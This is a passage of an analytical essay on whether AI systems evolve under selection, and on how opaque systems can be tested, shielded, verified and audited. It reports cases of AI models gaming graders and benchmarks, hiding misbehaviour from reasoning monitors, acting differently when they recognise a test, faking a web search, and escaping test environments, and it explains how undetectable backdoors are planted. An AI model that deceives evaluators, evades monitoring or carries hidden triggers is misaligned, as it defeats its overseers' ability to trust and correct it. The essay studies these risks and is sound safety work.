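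Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The calculation shows why they ask for so much. However, anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them, so this demand comes too late for openly released models.

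### Whether AI systems are domesticated

Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025, and the *PNAS* paper partly responds to them. They define domestication by who controls reproduction, so they count current AI systems as domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders selected many of them for meekness and obedience, which are close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems are subject to natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for selection without a breeder.

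This is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument as it stands. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show domesticated systems are safe. An army could have complete control over the reproduction of its AI systems and still breed them for lethality.

They also argue that market competition can favour safety, and point out that airlines became safer while competing for passengers. But passengers hear about crashes and avoid airlines that have them. Many people enjoy flattery, and some may not recognise it, so competition between assistants could easily favour flattery instead.

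Boudry continued the argument in *Domesticated, not feral*, a *PNAS* commentary of July 2026 that condenses his longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The essay disputes the claim that some current research is edging toward an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduce by themselves outside the experiment. One agent did cheat its way to a perfect score, but he still seems to be right, because researchers controlled the archive.

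The two sides disagree more about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that even if a company selects for docility, platforms may then select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. He says that if an AI system becomes addictive, the harm comes from somebody's wish for profit rather than from blind evolution.

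That may settle who is to blame, but not whether anyone could have predicted the result. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the case in between, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without meaning to change it. Users who recommend a flattering assistant do much the same. Each chooses deliberately, but nobody decides that assistants should flatter, and the criterion remains unwritten. Boudry's argument is stronger for selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, because users gain nothing from an assistant that resists being switched off and developers try to remove such behaviour.

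Deception is harder for the domestication view to handle. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive because they imitate human writing. He says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas developers respond to deception by retraining against it. But developers can only select against deception they detect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a study that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour rather than stopping it.

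They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This is evidence that capable agents will game a test, but not of natural selection, which would require the agents that gamed it to leave more descendants.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to the objection that people will only be able to judge complex AI systems by their outward traits. He accepts this but replies that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This counts against the opacity argument, since breeders had a lot of control over animals whose internals they couldn't explain. But breeders' control has sometimes failed without warning. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

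A dog also can't work out what its breeder is looking for, while a capable AI system might, and could then hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but the selfishness could come from something other than natural selection. In the Anthropic experiment on cheating at programming tests, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that reasoned about hiding harmful goals.

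Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such evolution is and how much certainty people need before they act. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology.

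### A simulation of safety testing

Safety tests also act as selection when developers build new models from the ones that pass. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each AI model as a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Models with higher scores leave more copies, and true value has no direct effect on copying.

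Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, even though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone. If signal and value follow bell curves centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs, those that are harmful but look good, is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, 17% when their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 0.8. After selection with an unrelated test, the share averaged 35%, because selection had removed beliefs that looked bad whether or not they did harm. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained.

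In a second version, beliefs came from three clusters: a good one, a neutral one, and a harmful one that looked just as good as the first. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Eicher finds this troubling, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the rise. The 32% includes every harmful belief that looks good, including many from the neutral cluster, whose average true value is only just above zero. Counted the same way, probably well over 10% of beliefs were deceptive at the start.

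Eicher then tried several remedies. When evaluators kept replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, average true value fell slightly. When evaluators instead became better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining both remedies with mutation, which randomly swapped beliefs between generations, lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that this combination also improved test scores, but in the reported results they were about the same as without any remedy.

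Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. A test can't remove harm that it doesn't measure, and evaluators improved because Eicher programmed them to. The simulation is more useful for showing that remedies can interact, so a measure that does harm by itself may help when combined with others. The percentages are not forecasts, because the simulation treats beliefs as independent and all evaluators as alike, and nobody knows the value of ρ for a real safety test.

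### A model of mutual dependence

Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection could favour AI systems that help people. In 1863, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. But dependence alone isn't enough for selection to favour helpful systems. If helpful systems make people richer, and people then buy more AI of every kind, unhelpful systems gain just as much without giving up anything to help.

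In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems belong to lineages that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, a system either helps people, which takes a fraction c of the resources it could have used to copy itself, or uses all of those resources for copying. With probability p, a failure affects the whole lineage at once. People can then restore some of the systems, and they tend to choose those that have helped them.

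In the simplest case, people restore every helper and nothing else, and a lineage can't restore itself. If a share f of its systems help, its long-run growth rate is

p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

where h is the number of copies a restored system leaves after a failure, and m is the number an unhelpful system leaves in a normal generation. A lineage with no helpers dies out at the first failure. A lineage with too many grows slowly the rest of the time. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

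p/f = (1 − p)c / (1 − cf), which gives f = p/c

Selection favours a lineage in which a fraction p/c of systems help (or all of them, if p/c is greater than 1), where p is the chance of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction of a system's resources that helping uses. If failures come in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, 20% of systems help. None of them needs to care about people, because helping is favoured for protecting the lineage against failures.

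People make mistakes, though, and a lineage may learn to repair itself. Let s be the probability that people restore a helper, and 1 − s the probability that they restore an unhelpful system by mistake. Let k be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. The best share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The table uses the same 2% and 10% as before.

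| Helpers that people restore (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (k) | Share of systems that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears when people judge it correctly less than about 86% of the time, or when a lineage can do about a fifth as much repair as people can. Lo and Zhao add that accurate judging may also die out, because it takes effort and people who make no effort still benefit. Strong penalties for unhelpful systems can also backfire if evaluation is imperfect, because a lineage may gain more by looking helpful or evading the penalty than by helping.

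The insurance result depends on systems in a lineage acting independently. If they all acted alike, the whole lineage would either help or not help in any given generation, so a mixture would offer no protection and selection would generally favour one behaviour or the other. Copies of one AI model share weights, so they may well behave alike. The 20% figure also depends on how long a generation is. The model therefore can't predict how helpful AI systems will become, but it gives reason to measure how accurately people reward help and how much AI systems still need people.

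### Inferring the pressure from what spreads

When nobody has written an objective, people can try to infer one from the traits that become more common. Hamilton did this for fig wasps because he knew that traits spread by leaving more descendants, and because the wasps' way of life was stable enough to describe with a few numbers. For AI assistants, "whatever gets copied" is also a correct description of the objective, but nobody can predict anything from it until they know which traits lead to copying.

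The Price equation doesn't provide this, because it measures how a trait is associated with copying, but not why. Suppose users prefer cheap assistants and don't care about flattery. Each cheap variant leaves 1.3 copies and each expensive one leaves 0.9, and three quarters of the flatterers are cheap, compared with one quarter of the rest. Flatterers then leave 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.2 copies on average and the others leave one, as before, so the share of flatterers again rises to 54.5%. But it would stop rising if every variant had the same price.

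A company could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen users variants that differ only in how much they flatter. Where people control copying and keep records of it, experiments like this can reveal an unwritten selection pressure well enough to predict that a particular trait will spread. The inferred pressure can then partly replace a written objective, although it is harder to obtain and may change if users or prices change.

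In an uncontrolled ecosystem, the prospects are much worse. Nobody would have a complete list of the copies, and those that hide best would be missing from any count. The selection pressure would also change each time people found a new way to remove them. We could still predict fairly safely that the systems left after repeated attempts at removal will be hard to remove, but not how they will avoid it. Ofria could have guessed that his digital organisms would find a way past his test, but he could hardly have guessed that they would do it by performing tasks at random.

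People would also need to know whether they were dealing with a breeder or an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that this distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing a system's capacity to evolve as part of existing risk management.

The bank's vendors still belong in the same category as breeders, because branches sign contracts and vendors keep sales records. An auditor could compare the programs that branches renewed with those they dropped, and might find that the decisions depended on the number of complaints. But she would have to think of checking complaints herself, because no document would contain that instruction.

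## Limiting a system without understanding its internals

An auditor who knows which loan programs the bank's branches favour may still be unable to explain how any of the programs reaches a decision. According to the fourth premise of the opacity argument, nobody can then reliably limit these programs in new situations. Requiring a loan officer's signature does limit them without that understanding, but the premise is harder to judge for limits that don't require someone to check every decision.

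Sotala and Yampolskiy separate external constraints on an AI's behaviour from designs that make the AI safe internally. They list confinement, an external constraint, among the most promising measures for the medium term, but both approaches they prefer for the long term concern internal design. Engineers already have several ways to limit systems they don't understand. Each relies on knowing something other than the mechanism, such as the conditions of use or the exact rule the system has to obey.

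### Testing from the outside

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so a tester who sees one can rule out such a high p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700.

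The bound is the same for a hand-written program and an evolved one, because it doesn't depend on how the system works. It requires that the trials resemble real use, that the system doesn't change afterwards, and that the tester can recognise a failure.

The bank could feasibly run such a test by submitting 3,000 matched pairs of applications. If the program treated every pair alike, the bank could conclude that the program treats fewer than one pair in a thousand differently. With a million applicants a year, up to 1,000 people could still get a different answer because of their race.

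Some systems need failure rates that no feasible test can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This isn't extravagant, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about some software and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

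t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability equals one half when t = t₀. A tester must therefore have already seen the system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure for it to have even odds of surviving the next billion.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

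These results concern software that people designed and could read, so the difficulty of learning much from a clean test record isn't particular to evolved systems. Littlewood and Strigini also show that anyone who wants high confidence after a short test must begin with a good reason to expect few failures. Knowledge of the mechanism can provide that reason, as it did for the analysts of Thompson's tone circuit.

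A developer might instead combine several weak assurances, for instance by evolving three loan programs separately and following the majority. If each program is wrong on one application in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Littlewood and Strigini warn that errors are rarely independent, even when separate teams write the programs, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of applications are hard, and each program independently gets a tenth of these wrong and makes no other mistakes. Each program is still wrong once in 1,000, but the majority is now wrong 280 times in a million, more than 90 times as often as when all errors were independent.

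In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. They write that faster computers allow far more simulated testing, but that people then have to ask whether they can trust the test environment and the program that judges the results. Feldt's aircraft simulator, for example, was not a trustworthy test environment.

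### When a system can tell tests from use

The 3/n bound also fails if a system behaves differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Suppose a system never fails in a test it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. Then only 30 of 3,000 trials without a failure are informative, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

Language models are getting better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect them better, and that the improvement follows a regular curve. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.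 The newest model in each company's family did best.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a larger gap when they had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

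A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may notice the test and behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. Some evidence suggests that behaviour does change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

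The evidence from robots is weaker. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But *SayDo* did not find that suspecting a test systematically affected outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but guessed that the robot was supposed to pour a liquid anyway to pass the test, and had the robot pour it.

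Testers can respond by making tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. By three measures, signs of test awareness then appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within two to five times the rates OpenAI saw after release.

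Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in estimating how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The method will probably also miss rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

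Running such a simulation doesn't require understanding the model, but it does require records of past use and some reason to expect that future use will be similar. Access to the internals could also help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six models, and in all six the detectors distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. In principle, an auditor could use such a detector to discard test prompts that it can tell from real ones, without knowing how the detected activity affects the model's behavior.

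### Shields

A shield is meant to prevent certain failures altogether, unlike a test, which estimates how often a system fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a monitor placed between a learning agent and its environment. The monitor either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. It interferes as little as possible, and its guarantee holds during and after learning. The method requires few assumptions about the learner, so it should also work for an evolved controller.

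Suppose an evolved controller drives a car along a row of grid squares that ends at a cliff. At each step, it can raise the car's speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and the car then moves forward a number of squares equal to its speed. A monitor that blocked only those moves that would take the car over the edge would act too late. If the car had three free squares ahead and a speed of three, the monitor would let it move to the last square, but the lowest speed available at the next step would be two, which would take it over the edge.

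Someone therefore has to calculate which speeds are safe at each distance from the cliff. A car that moves at speed v and then brakes as hard as it can covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 squares before it stops, so the shield allows speed v only if at least that many squares ahead are free.

| Free squares ahead | Highest speed the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 2 |
| 6–9 | 3 |

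If the controller selects a speed of three with five free squares ahead, the shield reduces it to two. As long as the car starts with enough room to stop, the shield can always choose a safe speed. This holds whether the controller is a table, a neural network or a convoluted circuit.

The shield does need a formal rule, here that the car never goes over the edge, and a model of how the car responds. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes fail once. With six free squares ahead, the shield allows a speed of three, which leaves three free squares. The shield then requires a speed of two, but the car slides on at three and reaches the last square. It cannot go slower than two at the next step, so it will go over the edge. The shield was correct for a dry road. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the model to be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. A shield that accounted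 for ice would make the car drive more slowly everywhere.

Software can now automate most of this work for simple grid worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which an agent has to cross a slippery floor without falling into lava. The user writes the rule as a formula but doesn't have to write or even read the model. The software generates the model from the grid world and computes the shield once, before training. It can do this because the grid world is itself a program. A motorway or a mortgage market isn't, so nobody can generate a model of one in the same way.

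The bank could use a shield to prevent harms visible in a single decision, such as an interest rate above the legal maximum. To prevent discrimination against applicants this way, it would first have to define discrimination precisely enough for a computer to check.

Shields can also create a danger. If the shield corrects unsafe actions without lowering the score, selection will not remove a candidate that drives toward a cliff at full speed. If a developer later removes the shield, the controller might be more dangerous than one that evolved without it.

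Isolating a system on its own computer is a simpler limit, but it also depends on people being right about the system's surroundings. In 2026, leading developers disclosed that AI agents had reached computers outside the test environments meant to contain them.

### Proofs about the internals

Robby's strategy is easy to prove things about, even though it is hard to summarise. For example, a program can test whether Robby will ever walk into a wall it can see by checking all 243 of its rules. When there is a wall next to Robby, the rule for that situation must not move it toward the wall or in a random direction. If every rule passes, the guarantee covers every possible grid, including those with the extra walls that ruined Robby's score.

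Formal verification provides guarantees of this kind for systems with too many situations to list. It uses the weights without explaining them. For example, suppose a tiny loan network has two inputs, income x₁ and savings x₂, both in units of $10,000. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is y = h₂ − h₁, and the network approves the loan if y is above zero. An auditor wants to know whether it approves everyone with an income between 2 and 3 and savings between 1 and 2. Instead of trying single applicants, she can push the whole ranges through the network:

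1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 2 = 5, so h₂ lies between 3 and 5.
3. y therefore lies between 3 − 2 = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5.

Since y is always above zero, the network approves every such applicant, including those nobody tested. The bounds are valid but wider than necessary. For these applicants y equals 2x₂, which lies between 2 and 4. The calculation combined the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, but no applicant has both. If the auditor needs to prove that y is at least 1.5, she can split the income range in half and repeat the steps. Each half gives a lower bound of 1.5.

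Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 cases, and doing the same for 100 inputs gives about 10^30. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying networks of such neurons is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their tool proved properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and nobody has come close to proving that one behaves safely in general.

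Someone also has to state the property in mathematical terms, which is much easier for "approves the loan" than for "is honest". Even then, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, and that description may not match reality. In Thompson's circuit, an extreme example, a proof based on the chip's configuration would have missed whatever physical effect stored the length of the pulse.

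In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they had not yet done so for any. Engineers have since proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. But in their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

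### Checking the output

People may not need to trust a system if they can check its output. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication.

Checking outputs suits evolutionary search well. For example, evolutionary search with language models has found new bounds for Zarankiewicz problems, which concern the maximum number of ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without some forbidden pattern. In the simplest version, no four ones may form the corners of a rectangle. To check a grid with 31 rows, a program compares all 465 pairs of rows and confirms that no pair has ones in two of the same columns. The check is equally reliable whether the grid came from a mathematician or a program that nobody can read. It shows that the grid is valid, but not that it has the most ones possible. Proof assistants such as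 Lean check mathematical proofs similarly, by testing each step against a small set of rules.

A check has to cover everything that matters. For GenProg's sorting program, which returned an empty list, a complete check would also have confirmed that the output contained the same numbers as the input. A computer could run this check after every use and reject any wrong result, so the check would work even if future inputs differed from past ones. But the program must also be unable to do anything except return a list, because checking the list wouldn't stop the program from deleting files, as another GenProg candidate did.

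The evaluator should also be independent of the search. Selection can exploit weaknesses in a check only if the check affects which candidates survive. A developer can break this independence by accident by rerunning the search until a program passes. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, so if 60 such programs take the test, about three will pass.

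Loan decisions don't allow this kind of checking. Nobody can confirm when a loan is approved that the borrower will repay it, and the bank may not find out for years. If the bank rejects an applicant, it may never learn whether they would have repaid.

### Restricting what can evolve

Developers can also rule out some behaviour before evolution starts by limiting what a candidate can be. If candidates are written in a language that has no instruction for deleting files, none of them can delete the correct answers. The bank could require every candidate to be a formula that adds up income, savings and years of employment, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. A higher income could then never lower an applicant's score. To be sure of this, the bank would need to understand the language and the software that runs it, but not the winning formula.

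These limits work only if people have correctly described what a candidate can do. Thompson's circuits could use any physical property of the chip, and addresses gave the bank's program some information about race. Tighter limits may also exclude the best solutions, as requiring a simple formula probably would for mortgages.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that people can't directly set the final state of a system that learns or evolves, but they can influence it through its starting state, the algorithm and the process of learning or evolution. He doubts that systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction would be especially likely to defer to humans. Still, he thinks people could have some control over their values by selecting for certain kinds of action.

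Selecting for actions gives much less assurance than restricting the language. The CoinRun agent performed the right actions throughout training but had learned the wrong goal. Breeders who control replication can at least select again when they notice a problem, but a restriction on the language applies even to problems nobody has noticed.

### Rice's theorem

If candidates can be arbitrary programs, no general checking tool can settle every question about their behaviour. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A program computes a partial function, meaning that it gives an answer for some inputs and may run forever on others. Rice proved that if some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

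The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a tool could decide P, and suppose that the function that never gives an answer lacks P. (If it has P, the same proof works for the property of lacking P.) Choose a program A whose function has P. For any program M and input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w and, if that ever stops, behaves like A. The new program has P if M stops on w, because it then computes the same function as A, and lacks P if M never stops, because it then never answers. So the tool could decide whether M stops on w, which Turing proved impossible.

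The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, whether evolved or written by hand. People can still prove things about particular programs or restrict evolution to programs that they can check. If a network reads a fixed number of bits and always gives an answer, a computer could in theory try every input, but this can take too long because each extra bit doubles the number of inputs.

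A checking tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know". Such results are less of a problem for an evolutionary search than for a programmer with one finished product, because the search produces many candidates and can discard every one that the tool can't decide.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a more specific limit on what audits can find. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount requested, so that the classifier is sure to approve them.

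One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly, the classifier behaves normally unless part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary applicants, who will almost never trigger the backdoor by chance, but it gives no protection against an applicant who has bought a valid signature.

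An auditor who read this classifier's code might notice the part that checks signatures. But for two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues found backdoors that an auditor can't feasibly detect, even with every weight and all the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. To plant one, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could prevent this particular trick by supplying the random numbers itself, which requires control over training but no understanding of the network.

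These backdoors need a malicious author, and training alone may not be able to hide a rule so well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. Training can install a hidden trigger rule this way only if it can learn the rule from those labels, so an auditor with full access and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

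The same reasoning seems to apply to evolution when the scores come from labelled examples, but not when a vendor tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko also assumes that the auditor already has examples of the trigger. These may be hard to get, so the result doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor.

Sometimes people can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove this for some tasks whose correct answers have a suitable structure. Suppose the correct answer to x is 3x, with all numbers reduced to their remainder after division by 101, and a user wants the answer for 17. She picks a random number, say 60, and asks the system about 60 and about 17 + 60 = 77. If the system is working properly, it returns 79 and 29. She subtracts the first from the second and gets −50, which reduces to 51, the correct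 answer for 17 (3 × 17).

Each question is random on its own, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing 17 as a trigger. If 1% of numbers are triggers, the user has at most a 2% chance of hitting one. She can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common answer, without ever looking inside the system. The bank couldn't protect itself this way because loan decisions lack this simple structure.

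### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. With only this black-box access, testers see how the system behaves only on the inputs they think to try, so they can easily miss unusual failures. They also can't study the system separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

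Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the system's weights and internal activity, and train it further. With the weights of a neural network, for example, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the output fastest toward a failure, instead of guessing. Training the system a little further may uncover a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

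This is a strong case for giving auditors access to internals, but it supports the opacity argument less than it might seem to. An auditor can use the weights to search for failures, or pass ranges of values through them, without being able to explain what the weights do. The case for outside-the-box access mostly supports knowing the training process, which the other side of the dispute also recommends.

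Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box audits more favorably. They regard black-box access as the minimum auditors should get, but point out that it has some advantages over access to internals. An auditor who sees a system treat two matched applicants differently can attribute the difference to the system with certainty, while evidence from its internals is less conclusive. The same audit also works on different kinds of systems and after a developer changes the training method. It costs less and doesn't expose trade secrets.

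They accept that black-box access isn't always enough, since it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two positions are therefore closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, only the team without access to the weights and training data failed, which supports broader access when the problem is a goal that nobody suspects.

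Cen and Alur propose deciding how much access to grant by treating an audit as a statistical test in which one side has to overturn a presumption. In the bank's case, the evidence needed depends heavily on the presumption. If the law presumes that the program is fair, the test with ten equally qualified applicants may be enough to overturn that. If the law presumes that the program treats at least one matched pair in a thousand unequally, the bank has to test about 3,000 pairs and find no differences.
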